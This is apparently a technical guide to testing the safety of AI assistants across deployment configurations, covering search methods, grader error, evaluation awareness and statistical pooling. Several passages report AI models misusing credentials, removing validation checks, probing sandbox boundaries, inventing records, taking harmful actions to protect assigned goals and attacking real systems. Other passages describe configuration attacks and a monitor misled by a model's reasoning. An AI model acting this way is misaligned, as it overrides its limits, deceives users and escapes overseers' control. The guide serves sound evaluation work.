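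*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. A search that is good at finding failures may give no estimate of how often they occur, so the developer should decide which task it needs to do before starting.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are too expensive to run everywhere. It has five steps:

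1. Test a few initial configurations, such as the rows of a small covering array.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts every configuration's failure rate and the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Give each configuration a score that rises with both its predicted rate and its uncertainty.
4. Test the configuration with the highest score, or a batch of them.
5. Add the results, refit the surrogate and go back to step 3.

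For step 3, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, describe a common rule called the upper confidence bound:

score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + λσ(*x*),

where μ is the prediction for configuration *x*, σ is its standard deviation, and the developer chooses λ. With λ = 0, the search stays close to failures it has already found and may miss worse ones elsewhere. A large λ sends trials to configurations unlike any tested so far.

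The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar failure rates. Moss and colleagues measure similarity by numerical distance. Types of system prompt have no such distance, but the developer can count the number of factors, *d*, on which two configurations differ and assume a correlation of ρᵈ between their failure rates, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The surrogate works with log-odds, and its predictions are

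μ(*x*) = *m* + *k*(*x*)ᵀ(*K* + *N*)⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *s*² − *k*(*x*)ᵀ(*K* + *N*)⁻¹*k*(*x*).

*y* holds the measured log-odds, and *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance that the developer expects before testing. *K* holds the covariances between tested configurations (*s*²ρᵈ for each pair), and *k*(*x*) holds those between *x* and each tested configuration. *N* is the sampling noise in each measurement. Log-odds measured from few failures are noisy, so they affect the predictions less.

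### One round with numbers

In the reduced example with 32 configurations, suppose the developer expects failure rates of around 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. That puts most rates between 0.1% and 7%. It sets ρ to 0.7 and runs 300 trials in each of three configurations:

- everything off: 3 failures
- tools and long context on: 9 failures
- operator prompt, retrieval and memory on: 3 failures.

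Adding half a failure and half a success to each count keeps the log-odds finite. With that adjustment, the formulas give these predictions, converted from scores back to failure rates.

| Untested configuration | Predicted rate | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, long context and one other | 2.1% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| Tools, long context and two others | 1.7% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| All five | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
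| Tools alone, or long context alone | 1.8% | 3.4% | 6.3% |

With λ = 1, the developer would add one factor to the worst configuration found so far. With λ = 2, it would add two, because the surrogate is less certain about configurations further from those already tested. Three configurations tie for the top score because nothing yet distinguishes operator prompt, retrieval and memory.

Suppose the developer tests the configuration with tools, long context, retrieval and memory, and 24 of 300 trials fail. The measured rate is 8%, but the surrogate predicts 7.5% because the earlier results pull the estimate down. The prediction for the configuration with all five factors rises from 1.5% to 3.7%. The prediction for tools, long context and retrieval rises from 2.1% to 4.4%, but with the operator prompt in place of retrieval it stays at 2.1%. With λ = 2, the next test would be tools and long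 context with either retrieval or memory.

### Rare failures and isolated ones

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of trials, 300 trials will show none about 74% of the time. Most configurations then look identical, so the surrogate has no differences to learn from. Running only one trial per test case makes this worse because, as *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) points out, unsafe behaviour can be possible in a configuration but rare. The developer can use harder test cases or a graded score to guide the search, then count actual failures.

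Bayesian optimisation also relies on similar configurations showing some sign of a failure. If the assistant leaks data only when tools, retrieval and memory are all on, configurations with only two of them on look safe. A surrogate fitted to those configurations will steer the search away from the dangerous combination. Random selection or a covering array of strength 3 would be more likely to find it.

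The evidence for the method also comes from simpler problems. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways, varying only the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway. With eight factors, most of them categorical, it is crude to assume that a single value of ρ fits them all. The developer can estimate a separate value for each factor, but this requires more results.

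### Bandit methods

Bandit methods treat each configuration as a separate option and give more trials to those that look worst. For example, successive halving could divide the 9,600 trials by running 100 in each of the 32 configurations, 200 more in each of the worst 16, and 400 more in each of the worst 8. Those last 8 would get 700 trials each, compared with 300 under an even split.

Bandit methods don't assume that similar configurations fail at similar rates, so they still work when one configuration fails and those like it don't. But they have to try every configuration at least once, which is impractical for 43,200. They can also discard a failing configuration too early. A configuration with a 3% failure rate has a 5% chance of showing no failures in its first 100 trials, and would then probably be dropped before the second round.

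### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a random set of tests and repeatedly recombines those with the worst results. For example, if one test has a customer-service prompt and a payment tool, and another has a coding prompt and a very long context, the search could produce a test with the customer-service prompt, the payment tool and the very long context. It then makes a few random changes, corrects impossible combinations, runs the new tests and keeps those with the worst results.

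*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to chatbots. It searched over features of the user's message, such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors, and used a language model to write a message matching each combination. The search problem has the same form as a search over configurations, but the results are only indirect evidence about configuration search because these features aren't deployment settings.

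The safety tests had 5,600 combinations of eight features and a two-hour limit, while tests of an in-car navigation assistant had about 11.7 million combinations of 13 features and a three-hour limit. Each search kept a population of 20 tests, and a run usually executed about 1,000 tests. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many. The baselines were random selection, a combinatorial method based on four-way combinations, and, for the safety tests, ASTRAL, an existing tool that tries to cover combinations of features.

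A judging model scored each reply from 0 to 1 during the safety searches, because a yes-or-no verdict gives an evolutionary search little information to guide it. A binary verdict then determined which tests counted as failures. The judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation. A search guided by the judge also keeps tests that the judge wrongly marks as failures, so some of the extra failures may not be real.

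A search can also keep finding the same failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that methods for finding failures tend to converge on one failure, such as the most severe, without exploring the others.

In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), Sorokin and colleagues rewarded tests that differed from the failures already found and replaced some tests that weren't failing with new ones far from those failures. The study added a car-control assistant with 1.87 billion combinations and ran over a million tests, with a two-hour limit for each search. The table gives the average number of failures found per search for four of the study's 18 pairings of system and model.

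| System and model | STELLAR | Diversified search | Four-way combinations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.5 | 49.0 | 26.8 | 21.0 |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-5 | 209.3 | 115.6 | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-5 | 190.7 | 142.0 | 126.3 | 123.0 |
| Open-source car control, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.4 | 31.7 | 45.5 | 15.7 |

STELLAR found the most failures in most of the 18 pairings. On BMW's car-control prototype, however, guided search was significantly better than the other methods with only one of three models. With GPT-5 on that prototype, the four-way method found 36.2 failures, compared with 28.5 for diversified search.

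To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. Diversified search and random selection both reached 78% of the groups on average, the four-way method 73% and STELLAR 72%. They sampled the same number of failures from each method, so STELLAR's longer full lists may still contain as many kinds. The gap was larger for the safety questions, where random selection reached 65% and STELLAR 50%. A developer that wants many examples of a known problem should therefore use guided search, but should keep some random tests to discover other problems.

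### Adaptive stress testing

An agent's failure may depend on a sequence of events as well as its configuration. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence that leads to a failure, and demonstrates this on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the failures are near-collisions. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would suit comparing two versions of a model.

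Suppose the shop's order database times out in 1% of refund conversations, and in 5% of those the customer repeats the request and the assistant pays twice. This sequence occurs in 1 in 2,000 refund conversations. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) states that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. But the bound applies to each sequence separately, so a hundred other sequences, each half as likely, could together cause double refunds in up to 2.5% of refund conversations. The bound also fails if the search has missed a more likely sequence.

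### Searching an agent's settings directly

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searched the configurations of personal assistant agents whose owners can edit files that set the agent's personality, memory, information about the user and scheduled tasks. It tested whether ordinary-looking settings could lead an agent to do something harmful that nobody had asked for. All the tools were simulated.

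The search starts from a default installation and keeps an archive of the configurations it has tried. In each round it picks one from the archive, and a language model proposes five variations, each changing a single file. The chance of picking configuration *i* is

0.2/*A* + 0.8 × exp(0.4*h*ᵢ) / Σ exp(0.4*h*ⱼ),

where *A* is the number of configurations in the archive and *h* is higher for those that came closer to the harmful action. If the archive holds two configurations whose scores differ by 5, the search picks the better one about 80% of the time. The first term ensures that it sometimes returns to the other.

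The search tested up to 125 configurations for each of 1,590 harmful actions and found one that produced the action in 39.2% of cases. The actions involved 473 popular skills, which are installable instruction files that an agent follows to use an outside service. The search succeeded at least once for 75.1% of the skills. A separate judge found no manipulative or explicit instructions in 91.8% of the successful configurations.

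Changing one file was enough for only 8.3% of the actions. Most successes needed changes to two or three files, so testing one file at a time would have missed them. About 69% of the successes involved changes to the scheduled tasks, which the agent runs without a user present. Agents running these tasks tended not to contact the user for confirmation. A developer could therefore add "started by a user or by a schedule" to its list of factors.

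### Auditor agents

A language model can also run the whole search. OpenAI gives its auditor agents considerable computing power and lets them change tasks and environments based on how the model responds. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing validation checks that got in the way, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

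Unlike a fixed grid search, an auditor agent can try settings that nobody listed as factors, but it usually has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) observes that language models used for this kind of search typically work from text summaries of past trials. It proposes adding a surrogate, so that the language model suggests what to try and the surrogate estimates what is still uncertain.

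These findings do not show how often the behaviour occurs in use. Auditors try situations where they expect trouble, and nobody knows how often real users create the same situations. If 10 of 1,000 attempts produced a leak, the rate in use could be far above or below 1%. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a joint exercise, it was likewise mainly interested in the most concerning actions the models might take. OpenAI uses other methods to measure frequency, such as monitoring real work. When an audit reveals a gap in its fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new test that it can run on every model.

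### Retesting what the search finds

As with any worst-case rate, the highest failure rate measured in a search is usually higher than the true rate. An adaptive search can make this worse if noise leads it to spend its next trials on similar configurations. A surrogate reduces the overestimate, but only as far as its assumptions are right.

To correct this bias, the developer can hold back 1,500 of its 9,600 trials and use them to retest the five worst configurations, with 300 trials each. In each configuration, a true failure rate of 2% would produce about 6 failures, and a rate of 8% about 24. The developer should report the retest rate alone, because combining it with the original results would bring back some of the bias. The retest should also use new test cases, in case the search found an oddity in the original ones.

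Stopping at the first failure makes retesting even more important. Nöther and colleagues ran each configuration once and ended the search as soon as one produced the harmful action. If the files made no difference and every run had a 0.4% chance of producing that action, a search of 125 runs would still succeed about 39% of the time, the same share as in the study. The study's successes came after 8 rounds on average, whereas chance would give about 12. That could mean the search was improving as it went, or that some actions were easier to produce than others. Running each successful configuration and the default installation a few hundred times would show how much the files matter.

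### Recovering a rate from search results

The developer can still estimate the usage-weighted rate from an adaptive search if it records the probability with which it drew each configuration. This is called importance sampling. If configuration *i* has a share of use *w*ᵢ and the search drew it with probability *q*ᵢ, each trial counts with weight *w*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ:

*R* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ (*w*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the *n* trials and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The probabilities may change from round to round, as long as the developer records the value that applied to each trial. Every configuration in use must also have some chance of selection. A search that always tests the highest score doesn't meet this condition, so Moss and colleagues also describe a version that draws configurations at random, with higher scores more likely.

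The three assistants from the comparison of averages and worst cases have a usage-weighted rate of 1.94 failures per 10,000 requests. Suppose a search draws the memory assistant 80% of the time, the messaging assistant 15% and the look-up assistant 5%.

| Assistant | Share of use | Trials | Failures | Weight per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.1% | 7,680 | 384 | 0.00125 |
| Messaging | 4.9% | 1,440 | 1 | 0.327 |
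| Look-up | 95% | 480 | 0 | 19 |

The raw failure rate is 4%, about 200 times too high. The weighted estimate is (384 × 0.00125 + 1 × 0.327)/9,600, or 0.84 per 10,000, which is much closer but still less than half the true rate. The search gave too few trials to the look-up assistant, which handles nearly all the requests, so a single failure there would have raised the estimate to about 21 per 10,000.

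Drawing a fifth of the trials in proportion to use would prevent the largest errors. Every *q*ᵢ would then be at least 0.2*w*ᵢ, so no weight could exceed 5. An auditor agent's results cannot be reweighted this way, because nobody knows the probability that the agent would choose a particular situation.

### Measuring a search with planted faults

If a search finds no failures, the developer needs to know how likely it was to find one if any existed. The developer can't use the rule of three to work this out for the whole grid, because the search didn't choose configurations at random, either in proportion to use or by another known rule. The developer can instead plant faults and count how many the search finds.

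For the shop, an engineer could write a small program that makes a test copy of the assistant leak invented customer data in 20% of trials when tools, retrieval and memory are all on. The people running the search wouldn't know the trigger. A cheaper version replaces the model with a table of invented failure rates, so the developer can rehearse the search thousands of times before paying for any real trials. The table version tests only the choice of configurations, because it doesn't use a real model or a real judge.

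*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* applied the idea to auditor agents by training unusual behaviours into models and checking whether the agents found them. An agent designed to search broadly for problems found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. Another agent, which builds tests for a particular behaviour, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how well an agent detects the faults that are hardest to find.

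Ten faults also give only a rough estimate of the search's success rate. Finding 7 of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and finding all 10 would show only that the rate was above 74%, with 95% confidence. Running many copies of an agent from the same starting point gives a better estimate for each planted fault, but measuring how well the search works across different kinds of fault requires planting more kinds.

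Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious fault exists, and its search finds 70% of such faults. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. If the search finds only 10% of such faults, the chance falls only to about 18%. Both figures assume that the planted faults used to test the search are about as hard to find as the real one would be. To avoid planting easy ones, the developer can base some of them on failures that its own tests missed and operators reported after earlier releases.

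## Telling real configuration effects from measurement errors

Suppose the shop's assistant shows twice as many failures with a long context as with a short one. The long context may have made the assistant less safe, or it may have made the program that grades the transcripts less accurate, or made the test easier for the model to recognise. Changing the configuration can change the measurement as well as the behaviour, so the developer has to check the measurement before reporting an effect.

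Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard, Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a change altered its behaviour. Comparing two configurations is the second kind of test, so everything else has to stay the same, including how well the developer detects failures.

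### Graders that make more mistakes in some configurations

An automatic grader misses some real failures and flags some safe transcripts. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and *f* its false positive rate, the share of safe trials that it flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the measured rate is

*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If an assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%. In 10,000 trials, the assistant fails 10 times and the grader catches nine of these failures, but it also flags about 100 safe transcripts. If long transcripts raise the false positive rate to 2%, perhaps because they contain more passages the grader can misread, the measured rate nearly doubles to about 2.1%, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

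Grader errors can also hide a real effect. If long context raises the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.15% but lowers the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the grader detects failures in 0.09% of trials either way.

In principle, the developer can correct the measured rate with

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

When failures are rare, this requires a very precise value of *f*. If the developer estimates the false positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, twice the true one. If it uses 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a 1% false positive rate to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 safe transcripts checked by people.

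Having people read every transcript the grader flags takes much less work. If the developer splits its 9,600 trials evenly between short and long contexts, the grader flags about 52 short transcripts and 100 long ones. Reviewers who don't see which configuration each transcript came from would find about four real failures in each group, and the apparent doubling would disappear.

Finding failures the grader missed is harder. If reviewers read 300 unflagged transcripts and find no failures, up to 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still contain one, which is ten times the true failure rate. The developer can instead edit 100 transcripts from each configuration so that the assistant pays an unverified customer, then count how many the grader flags. If it flags 90 of the 100, its estimated sensitivity to failures like these is between about 82% and 95%.

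Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. The developer should do this for each configuration, because a grader can score well overall and still do badly on one configuration. Business Standard lists several biases that could cause this, such as favouring longer answers or passing a harmful reply because it includes a warning. An operator prompt that asks for warnings could therefore lower the measured rate of harmful replies without making the replies less harmful.

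A grader's verdict can also depend on whether it sees the model's reasoning. During a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic later ran a monitoring model on the transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. This is a single transcript, but a developer comparing a configuration that records reasoning with one that doesn't should give the grader the same kind of information for both.

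The unit of scoring matters too. Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, a conversation with four replies fails 2% of the time and one with twenty fails 9.5% of the time. Users face more risk in the longer conversation, but its individual replies are no less safe. Reporting the failure rate per reply as well as per conversation makes this clear.

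### The same choice through different interfaces

A model may act differently depending on whether it answers a question, describes what it would do or calls a tool. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 94 conflicts in which it could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful. They presented each conflict in several ways.

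| How the model met the conflict | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Short scenario, describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Short scenario, makes a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the facts shown but the option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

The two short-scenario tests differed only in the form of the response. The share of responses that chose either harm or refusal was similar (91.7% in free text and 86.9% with tools), but the harmful share of those choices rose from 52.1% in free text to 84.9% with tools. A developer that tested the shop's assistant by asking what it would do could therefore underestimate how often it makes improper refunds when it can call the payment tool.

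Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, tested whether models respond to the same safety fact through different interfaces. They wrote 300 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed or prohibited an upload. Sensitivity is how much that fact changes the model's response, in percentage points. For a question about safety, it is

P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe),

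and for a choice of action, it is

P(take the action | safe) − P(take the action | unsafe).

| Model | Asked whether the action is safe | Must take the action or stop | Chooses its next action freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

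When asked, GLM classified 59.4% of the unsafe actions as ones that should be blocked, but it took 98.3% of the unsafe actions when it could choose freely. Its answers to safety questions would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent built on it behaves.

There is no simple correction for this. In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how they framed the decision and which actions were available. Framing the decision as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Limiting the model to taking the action or stopping raised DeepSeek's sensitivity by 20.4 points on average but lowered Gemma's by 6.3. These tests recorded only the first response, before any tool ran, so they don't show how a full run would have ended.

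Some interface effects are real. If operators give the model tools, a higher rate of harmful tool calls is a property of their configurations. The error is measuring one interface and reporting the result as if it applied to another, as with the multiple-choice scores in Gringras's study. The developer can check for this error by running the same few hundred cases through the test interface and the one operators use. The cases should include verified customers as well as unverified ones, in case the assistant makes few improper refunds only because it rarely gives refunds at all.

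### Runs that never reach the decision

A configuration can also look safe because the model doesn't get far enough to do harm. In the mailbox test with a 2.8% harmful rate, 84% of runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two parts of the rate:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × harmful share of those decisions.

Here the model reached a decision in 16% of runs, and about 18% of those decisions were harmful. These figures are approximate because one author checked 30 runs by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on only 25. The 18% also may not apply to the unfinished runs, since the conflicts the model resolved may have been unusual. The developer can find out more by starting some trials at the point where the agent already has all the facts.

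Removing a component, which researchers call an ablation, can cause the same problem. Suppose the shop's payment software needs a code from the identity-checking tool, and the developer removes that tool to see whether the assistant becomes less safe. Improper refunds fall from 12 to 3 in 300 unverified requests, but proper refunds also fall, from 285 to 60 in 300 verified requests. Both fell sharply, probably because payments failed without the code rather than because the assistant became more careful. The developer could keep the rest of the workflow running by replacing the tool with a stand-in that returns a correctly formatted code, but this would test a faulty identity check rather than a missing one.

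A broken workflow can also raise the measured failure rate. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also broke into a third party's machine. Before the trials begin, the developer should therefore check that the model can stop the task in each configuration.

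### Simulated tools and evaluation awareness

A simulated tool may leave out the conditions that cause a failure. If the shop's real database sometimes times out and the assistant then refunds the customer twice, tests with a simulated database that always answers will show no double refunds in any configuration. The developer would wrongly conclude that adding the payment tool is safe. To check the simulator, the developer can replay recorded calls through it and compare its replies with the real ones, separately for each tool set. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to an inaccurate environment, so this check is worth making even when a simulation looks convincing.

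A poor simulation can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 4% of trials when it doesn't recognise a test and 1% when it does. With memory off, it recognises 5% of tests, so the measured leak rate is 3.85%. With memory on, the invented customer notes look artificial and it recognises 30%, which lowers the rate to 3.1%. The difference comes entirely from the artificial notes, but it could be mistaken for a safety benefit of memory.

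Recognising a test can instead make a model act worse. Anthropic recreated some of its incidents in simulation and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated some part of the situation as fake. The two newer models did so less often, which explains part of the gap, but even when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm.

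The developer can count how often the model's output mentions being tested in each configuration, but the output doesn't include everything that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk assessment. If the developer drops the trials in which the model mentions being tested, the remaining trials will contain a different mix of cases in each configuration.

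Changing one cue at a time gives stronger evidence. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website during a test, and Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with small changes. The model acted against the site in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays that added a domain record showing a long-established business. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model's behaviour depended more on whether access seemed permitted than on signs that the site was real. To test memory in the same way, the developer could replace the invented notes with realistic ones and keep everything else unchanged.

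In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it revised that account, saying it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

### Checking the configuration that actually ran

Those incidents began with an error in the test setup. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside evaluation company, knew that an environment Irregular supplied did have access. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

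The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the first three incidents, so the two accounts don't fully match on how far the fault extended.

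Mislabelled runs distort comparisons between configurations. Suppose an agent's failure rate is 2% without internet access and 6% with it, but a quarter of the runs labelled "no internet" actually have access. The failure rate for runs with that label is then 3%, so the measured effect of internet access is 3 points instead of 4. If all of them have access, the measured effect is zero.

Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Before each batch of trials, a program could check other factors by listing the tools the model receives, retrieving a marked document and reading back a marked memory. These checks show whether the configuration works as intended, which a settings file alone cannot show.

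### What to record for each run

SC Media argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a customer, months later, whether its runs used a faulty setup. To answer that question and to investigate the other errors above, a developer needs a record of each run containing:

- the date, run number, model version and sampling settings
- the complete text sent to the model, including tool descriptions, retrieved passages and memories
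- the versions of the scaffold, tools and simulators
- the safeguards that were on, and their versions
- the network access and permissions found by testing, as well as those intended
- the version of the test case and the systems the model was allowed to touch
- every action and tool result, and whether the run ended in harm, refusal, completion or none of these
- the grader's version, instructions and verdict, and any human verdict
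- the location of the stored transcript and network logs.

If a developer recorded the network access measured in each run, it could find the affected runs by searching those records instead of having a model read the transcripts.

It's important to record the grader's version, because a new grader can change a score even if the model stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered a published score for Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved detector found three more cases of cheating. That change was tiny, but a new grader could have a much larger effect on the measured rate of a rare failure. If the developer changes graders partway through a comparison, it should regrade the earlier transcripts with the new one.

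## Estimating failure rates for configurations with few or no trials

Once the developer has checked its graders and test setup, it has reliable results for a small part of the grid. Some configurations have hundreds of trials, some have twenty, and most have none. To make useful estimates for those with few or none, the developer has to use results from the others, so the estimates depend on how alike the configurations are.

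### Separate, common and partly pooled estimates

Suppose the developer runs 20 trials in each of many configurations of the shop's assistant, and 1% of all trials fail. One configuration has no failures and another has three. Estimating each configuration's failure rate from its own trials alone gives 0% and 15%, and both could easily be far off. Using the overall rate of 1% for every configuration gives much more stable estimates but ignores any real differences between configurations.

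Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. A simple version describes how failure rates vary across configurations with a beta distribution, such as Beta(1, 99). This distribution has a mean of 1% and puts 95% of configurations below about 3%. After *x* failures in *n* trials, the estimate for a configuration is

(1 + *x*)/(100 + *n*),

as if the developer had already seen one failure in 100 trials there.

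| Result in 20 trials | Separate estimate | Common estimate | Partly pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures | 0% | 1% | 0.83% |
| 3 failures | 15% | 1% | 3.3% |

If a configuration has *n* trials of its own, they have a weight of *n*/(100 + *n*), which is one-sixth for 20 trials and three-quarters for 300. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) derives similar formulas for language model tests, for both graded scores and yes-or-no results.

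Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. On their own, 20 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, that limit drops to 2.5%. But the prior alone gives a limit of 3.0%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from data on other configurations.

The method is older than language models. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) compared pairs of classifiers on many datasets and found that analysing the datasets jointly gave lower estimation error than averaging the results on each one separately.

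### A hierarchical logistic model

The beta version treats all configurations as equally similar. A hierarchical logistic model also uses what the developer knows about their settings. For configuration *i*,

log-odds(*p*ᵢ) = *b* + Σ *a*ⱼ(*i*) + Σ *g*ⱼₖ(*i*) + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Here *b* is a baseline, *a*ⱼ(*i*) is the effect of factor *j*'s level in configuration *i*, and *g*ⱼₖ(*i*) is the interaction between factors *j* and *k*, included only for pairs the developer has reason to suspect of interacting. The last term, *u*ᵢ, is the configuration's deviation from the value predicted from its settings.

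The standard deviation of these deviations, τ, controls how much the estimates are pooled. If τ is 0.8 and the settings predict a failure rate of 2%, about two-thirds of configurations with that prediction have true rates between 0.9% and 4.3%. The developer estimates τ from the data along with the effects. It comes out near zero if measured rates differ from the predictions by no more than chance would explain, and the estimates then nearly match the predictions, but if the differences are much larger, τ is large and each configuration's estimate stays close to its own results.

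In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at AISI fitted hierarchical models like this to capability tests rather than safety tests. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. Neither figure is wrong, but they weight the domains differently. A developer pooling over configurations also has to choose weights, and could, for instance, weight the pooled estimates by usage.

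A second example concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, ten times at each setting, producing 11,650 results. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

On most GAIA tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate, therefore fitted the results better than a binomial distribution. In safety tests where a few cases cause nearly all the failures, adding a term for each test case to the statistical model accounts for the clustering.

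Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky for safety testing. Suppose one configuration has 9 failures in 300 trials, with an interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%, and another has none in 20, with an upper limit of about 14%. The first interval lies inside the second only because the second configuration has so few trials, and its true failure rate could still be 10%.

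A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods when data were scarce. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. AISI's *HiBayES* software can fit these models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework.

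### How pooling can hide a dangerous configuration

The configuration with three failures in 20 trials may have a true failure rate of 15%. Pooling would then make it look much safer than it is, with an estimated failure rate of 3.3% and a probability of about 7 in a million that the true rate is 15% or more.

This confidence comes from the Beta(1, 99) prior, which implies that only about one configuration in 10 million has a failure rate above 15%. The analysis therefore treats three failures as bad luck. If the true rate were 15%, the developer would need about 180 trials before the pooled estimate was likely to reach even 10%.

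A prior with a heavier tail reduces the problem by allowing for a few very unsafe configurations. Suppose 95% of configurations follow Beta(1, 99) and the other 5% follow Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 20%. Three failures in 20 trials now give an estimate of 11%, while no failures give 0.87%, almost the same as before. The estimates still depend on how common the developer thinks such outliers are. If the developer assumes 1% instead of 5%, the estimate for three failures drops to 6.3%.

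In the logistic model, the developer can get a similar effect by replacing the normal distribution for *u*ᵢ with Student's *t* distribution or a horseshoe prior. A horseshoe prior pulls most deviations close to zero but leaves large ones alone if the data support them.

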